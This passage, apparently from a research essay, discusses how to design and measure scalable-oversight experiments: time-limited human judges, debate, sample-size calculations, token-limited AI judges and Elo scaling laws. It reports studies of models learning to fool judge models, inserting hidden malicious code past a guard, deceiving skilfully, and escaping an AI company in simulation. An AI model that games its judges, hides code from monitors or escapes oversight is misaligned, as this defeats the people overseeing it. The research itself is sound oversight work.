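Research on training models with weak labels has run into related problems. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid where the weak model outperforms the supposed ceiling. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) found that differences in PGR between weak models gave no meaningful insight, and reported plain accuracy instead. Experiments that vary the time limit should also report plain accuracy instead of PGR at generous limits, where PGR is mostly noise.

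### A judge who trusts everything

A rising curve can also be misleading when the measurements are precise. Suppose the adviser is right 90% of the time and the judge simply copies its answers.

| Unaided accuracy | Accuracy when copying | Benefit | PGR with a ceiling of 93.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 10 points | 74% |
| 65% | 90% | 25 points | 88% |
| 50% | 90% | 40 points | 92% |

By both measures, the help works better the weaker the judge gets, although this judge would never catch a single error.

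Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, use a similar example to argue against using the judge's accuracy to score protocols. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on a sample of school mathematics problems, it chose the correct one over 90% of the time. A judge who believed everything the model wrote would therefore score high on accuracy.

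They propose the agent score difference instead, which measures how much better an adviser does by telling the truth:

log p(true) − log p(false)

p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the correct answer when the adviser argues for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives the wrong answer when the adviser argues for it. If p(true) is 0.8 and p(false) is 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29. If the judge always believes the adviser, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero.

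This measure needs no ceiling, so it doesn't break down when the judge has plenty of time. But it depends on how well a model argues for a wrong answer when the experimenter tells it to, a limitation that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge. A model that had learned to deceive might lie more skilfully.

### The missing experiment

Apparently nobody has randomly assigned judges to a wide range of time limits, with and without help, on the same questions. The pilot with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds came closest, but its range was narrow.

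A full version could give judges 90 seconds, five minutes, 15 minutes or unlimited time with the story. At each setting, judges would answer some questions alone, some with quotations for both answers, and some with a debate built on the same quotations. The quotations-only condition matters because, in earlier studies, quotations alone have helped judges at least as much as arguments.

The time limit should apply only to reading the story. Judges should have ample separate time for the debate, so that a shorter limit doesn't also leave them less time to use it. Hourly pay plus a bonus for correct answers would remove most of the incentive to finish early.

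Each judge should keep the same time limit throughout, so that a hurried pace doesn't carry over from a short limit to a longer one, but can work with all three kinds of help. In the single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues found that people who did well in one condition tended to do well in the others, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.43. Comparing each judge's results across the three kinds of help removes some of the variation caused by differences between judges.

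The unlimited arm would mainly establish the ceiling, since help could add only a few points there.

The experiment also needs judges who lack ability rather than time. Laypeople could answer legal or medical questions that they do badly on even after research, chosen so that their unaided accuracy matches that of the 90-second readers. The experimenters should check that match with laypeople whose answers weren't used to choose the questions.

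But science fiction and contract law differ in many ways besides the kind of gap. A cleaner design would give both groups the same questions about a long contract. Lawyers would have two minutes with it and laypeople an hour, with the lawyers' limit set so that, without help, both groups answer about 65% of the questions correctly. If a debate then raised the lawyers to 85% and the laypeople only to 70%, a time limit would be a poor stand-in for a gap in ability, at least in contract law. This version would cost more because it needs lawyers, although they would only work in two-minute stretches.

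### How many judgements it would take

Suppose judges are right about 75% of the time and the experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups, using the conventional 5% significance level. The number of independent judgements needed in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 1,180

The first bracket combines the significance level with the desired chance of detection, and 0.75 × 0.25 is the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer.

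That is enough data to test whether debate helps at one time limit, but testing whether it helps less at another limit takes more, because the experimenter has to compare two differences, each with its own error. Detecting a five-point change in the benefit takes about 2,350 judgements in each of four cells, or 9,400 in total.

Judgements by the same person aren't fully independent. If judges' true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of six points and each judge answers 50 questions, a comparison between different groups of judges needs about 2,280 judgements per group instead of 1,180. The change in benefit is less affected, because every judge works both with and without help and their general skill cancels out.

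The full design has 12 cells for the time limits and three for the ability gap. At 2,350 judgements per cell, it needs about 35,000 judgements. If each takes ten minutes on average, they would take around 5,900 hours and cost about $118,000 at $20 an hour. A smaller version with two time limits and two kinds of help, designed to detect a ten-point change, would need about 590 judgements per cell and cost around $8,000 in total.

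Collecting this many judgements is feasible, since the single-turn debate study collected about 4,400 in each of its three conditions, more than the full design needs per cell. If Parrish and colleagues had given half of their judges five minutes, they could have come close to detecting a five-point change in the value of the arguments.

### Limiting tokens instead of minutes

AI judges are much cheaper than human judges, and experimenters can weaken them by using a smaller model, hiding information, withholding a tool such as a calculator, or limiting how many tokens the model may write while reasoning. The token limit looks most like a time limit.

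Extra tokens often buy little. *PlaylistEval* (2026), which tests AI judges on very long video collections, gave Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite four levels of reasoning effort:

| Effort | Average output tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 364 | 51.7% |
| Low | 1,035 | 59.2% |
| Medium | 1,447 | 59.5% |
| High | 1,948 | 59.7% |

Almost all of the gain came from the first step. The paper concludes that the judge's main difficulty was finding the right evidence, which more thinking did little to fix.

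The effect of changing a judge's token budget also depends on the model and the prompt. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement with the reference grades stayed at 84% when its reasoning increased from 2,400 to about 10,400 tokens. For GPT-OSS-120B, agreement rose from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at the highest. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), which concerns omissions in clinical notes, allowing the judge to reason raised the score of a plain prompt by 0.101 but that of a carefully engineered one by only 0.013. Halving a token budget could therefore severely weaken one judge while leaving another unaffected.

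A very tight limit can prevent the judge from answering at all. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small judges with budgets between 10 and 8,192 tokens. At the lowest budget, models that always reason before answering used up all ten tokens before reaching a verdict. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) describes the same problem in grading mathematical solutions, where unfinished judgements can make a solution lose its majority even though no judge rejected it. The paper counts these judgements and recalculates the score as if they had all been approvals, which gives an upper limit on how much the budget distorted the result. Experimenters could do something similar for people who run out of time. In speed validation, Pang and colleagues scored a blank answer as wrong, which does not distinguish people who found nothing from people who needed slightly more time.

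The analogy between tokens and minutes is also weaker than it looks, because a limit on reasoning tokens doesn't stop a model from processing the whole story, which is already in its prompt. The model judge is more like someone who has read every page and must answer immediately. To imitate a reader with 90 seconds, an experimenter would have to restrict how much of the text the model can see.

### Using weaker models as judges

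Switching the judge model changes the judge's knowledge and reasoning, so it is closer to a real ability gap than a time limit is. But two models with the same unaided accuracy can respond very differently to help. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were both right about 85% of the time before a debate. With the debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose to 90.4% and Claude Sonnet 4's fell to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

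Unaided accuracy may be an incomplete measure partly because it doesn't capture judges' confidence. Carro and colleagues also found that judges who began with lower confidence gained more from debate. Readers given five minutes in the sandwiching study were unusually unsure of themselves, so they might gain more from a debate than equally accurate judges who felt certain.

The gap may also not be the right thing to vary. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models to produce mathematical solutions that a judge model would accept, and measured how readily they learned to fool it. One planned comparison paired a model of 0.5 billion parameters with a judge of 3 billion, and a model of 1.5 billion with a judge of 7 billion. The smaller judge had the larger lead relative to its model's size, yet its model reached the halfway mark for fooling it 3.5 times sooner.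 Late in training, the smaller judge accepted 86% of wrong answers and the larger one 54%.

Across 12 pairings, models fooled judges less deeply when the judges were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones (a correlation of −0.69). The relationship with the gap was less clear (−0.30). Wang could not formally separate the two explanations with so few pairings. In all but one, the judge was at least as large as the model, whereas scalable oversight is about judges who are less capable than the model. Still, the result is a reason to vary the strength of the debaters as well as the judge's time. If only the judge's time varies, a wider gap always means a worse judge, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

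### Could minutes go on a common scale?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured oversight across many gap sizes by using the Elo system from chess. They had language models play four games in which a guard tries to catch or resist an opponent. If the guard's rating is G and the opponent's is H, the guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

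A guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in 11.

Engels and colleagues rate each model separately as a guard and as an opponent in each game, then plot these ratings against the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena. They expect the line to be flat where a model is too weak to play at all, rise where ability improves play, and flatten again where the model already plays as well as possible. A simple counting game produced this shape, but the data from the oversight games often showed only part of it.

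The four games gave quite different curves. In a game about hiding malicious code, stronger models improved faster at inserting it than at finding it. In debate, where the judge acts as the guard, stronger models made better judges but hardly more persuasive debaters. The pattern was similar on QuALITY with the stories hidden from the judge, but on another set of reading questions, performance barely changed with model strength in either role.

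Engels and colleagues also calculated the chance of success when the overseer starts 400 general points below the final system. They allowed a chain of intermediate models, each overseeing the next, and chose the best number of steps. Success ranged from 9.4% in a simulated escape from an AI company to 51.7% in debate, which is barely above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin.

The three-part shape could also describe a reader. A few more seconds with a long story may add nothing, the next ten minutes may add a lot, and an extra hour after finishing it may add nothing again. An experimenter could place a timed reader on the debate scale by having people with different limits judge the same debates as the models. If one group is right 70% of the time and another 80%, the difference is about 94 points:

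400 × log₁₀(4 / 2.33) ≈ 94

The numbers in the bracket are the odds of being right, 80 to 20 and 70 to 30. This gives a rating for judging those particular debates. Treating it as a general rating is much harder to justify, because a judge with only 90 seconds still has all their prior knowledge. The limit may lower their rating by hundreds of points on a long story but not at all on a one-line sum.

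It is unclear even how many points extra time is worth. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) offers a reference rate for AI agents of 400 points for every tenfold increase in computation. Suppose one agent makes ten independent attempts at a task, another makes one, and each submits its best. All 11 attempts are equally likely to be the best, so the first agent wins ten times out of 11, which is a lead of 400 points. An agent that gains less than 400 points from ten times the computation would do better to make several separate attempts, provided something can identify the best one.

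QuALITY's readers scored 48.2% with 45 seconds and 91.2% without a time limit, a gain of about 420 Elo points if each question is treated as an opponent. The untimed readers spent about 55 minutes on a story and answered 20 questions about it, so they had 73 times as much time with the text but less than four times as much per question. The gain per tenfold increase in time is well below 400 points by the first measure and well above 400 by the second.

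A shared scale would also need a rule connecting ability to accuracy. Jiang and colleagues assume in their mathematical model that a single increasing function maps capability to unaided accuracy for both judges and advisers. If that held for judges with time limits, an experimenter could infer a judge's capability from their score and match a person given five minutes with a story to a particular model. The opposite reactions of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 suggest that such a match wouldn't predict what happens once the judge gets help. An experiment could test this by having lawyers with two minutes and laypeople with an hour judge debates about the same contract.
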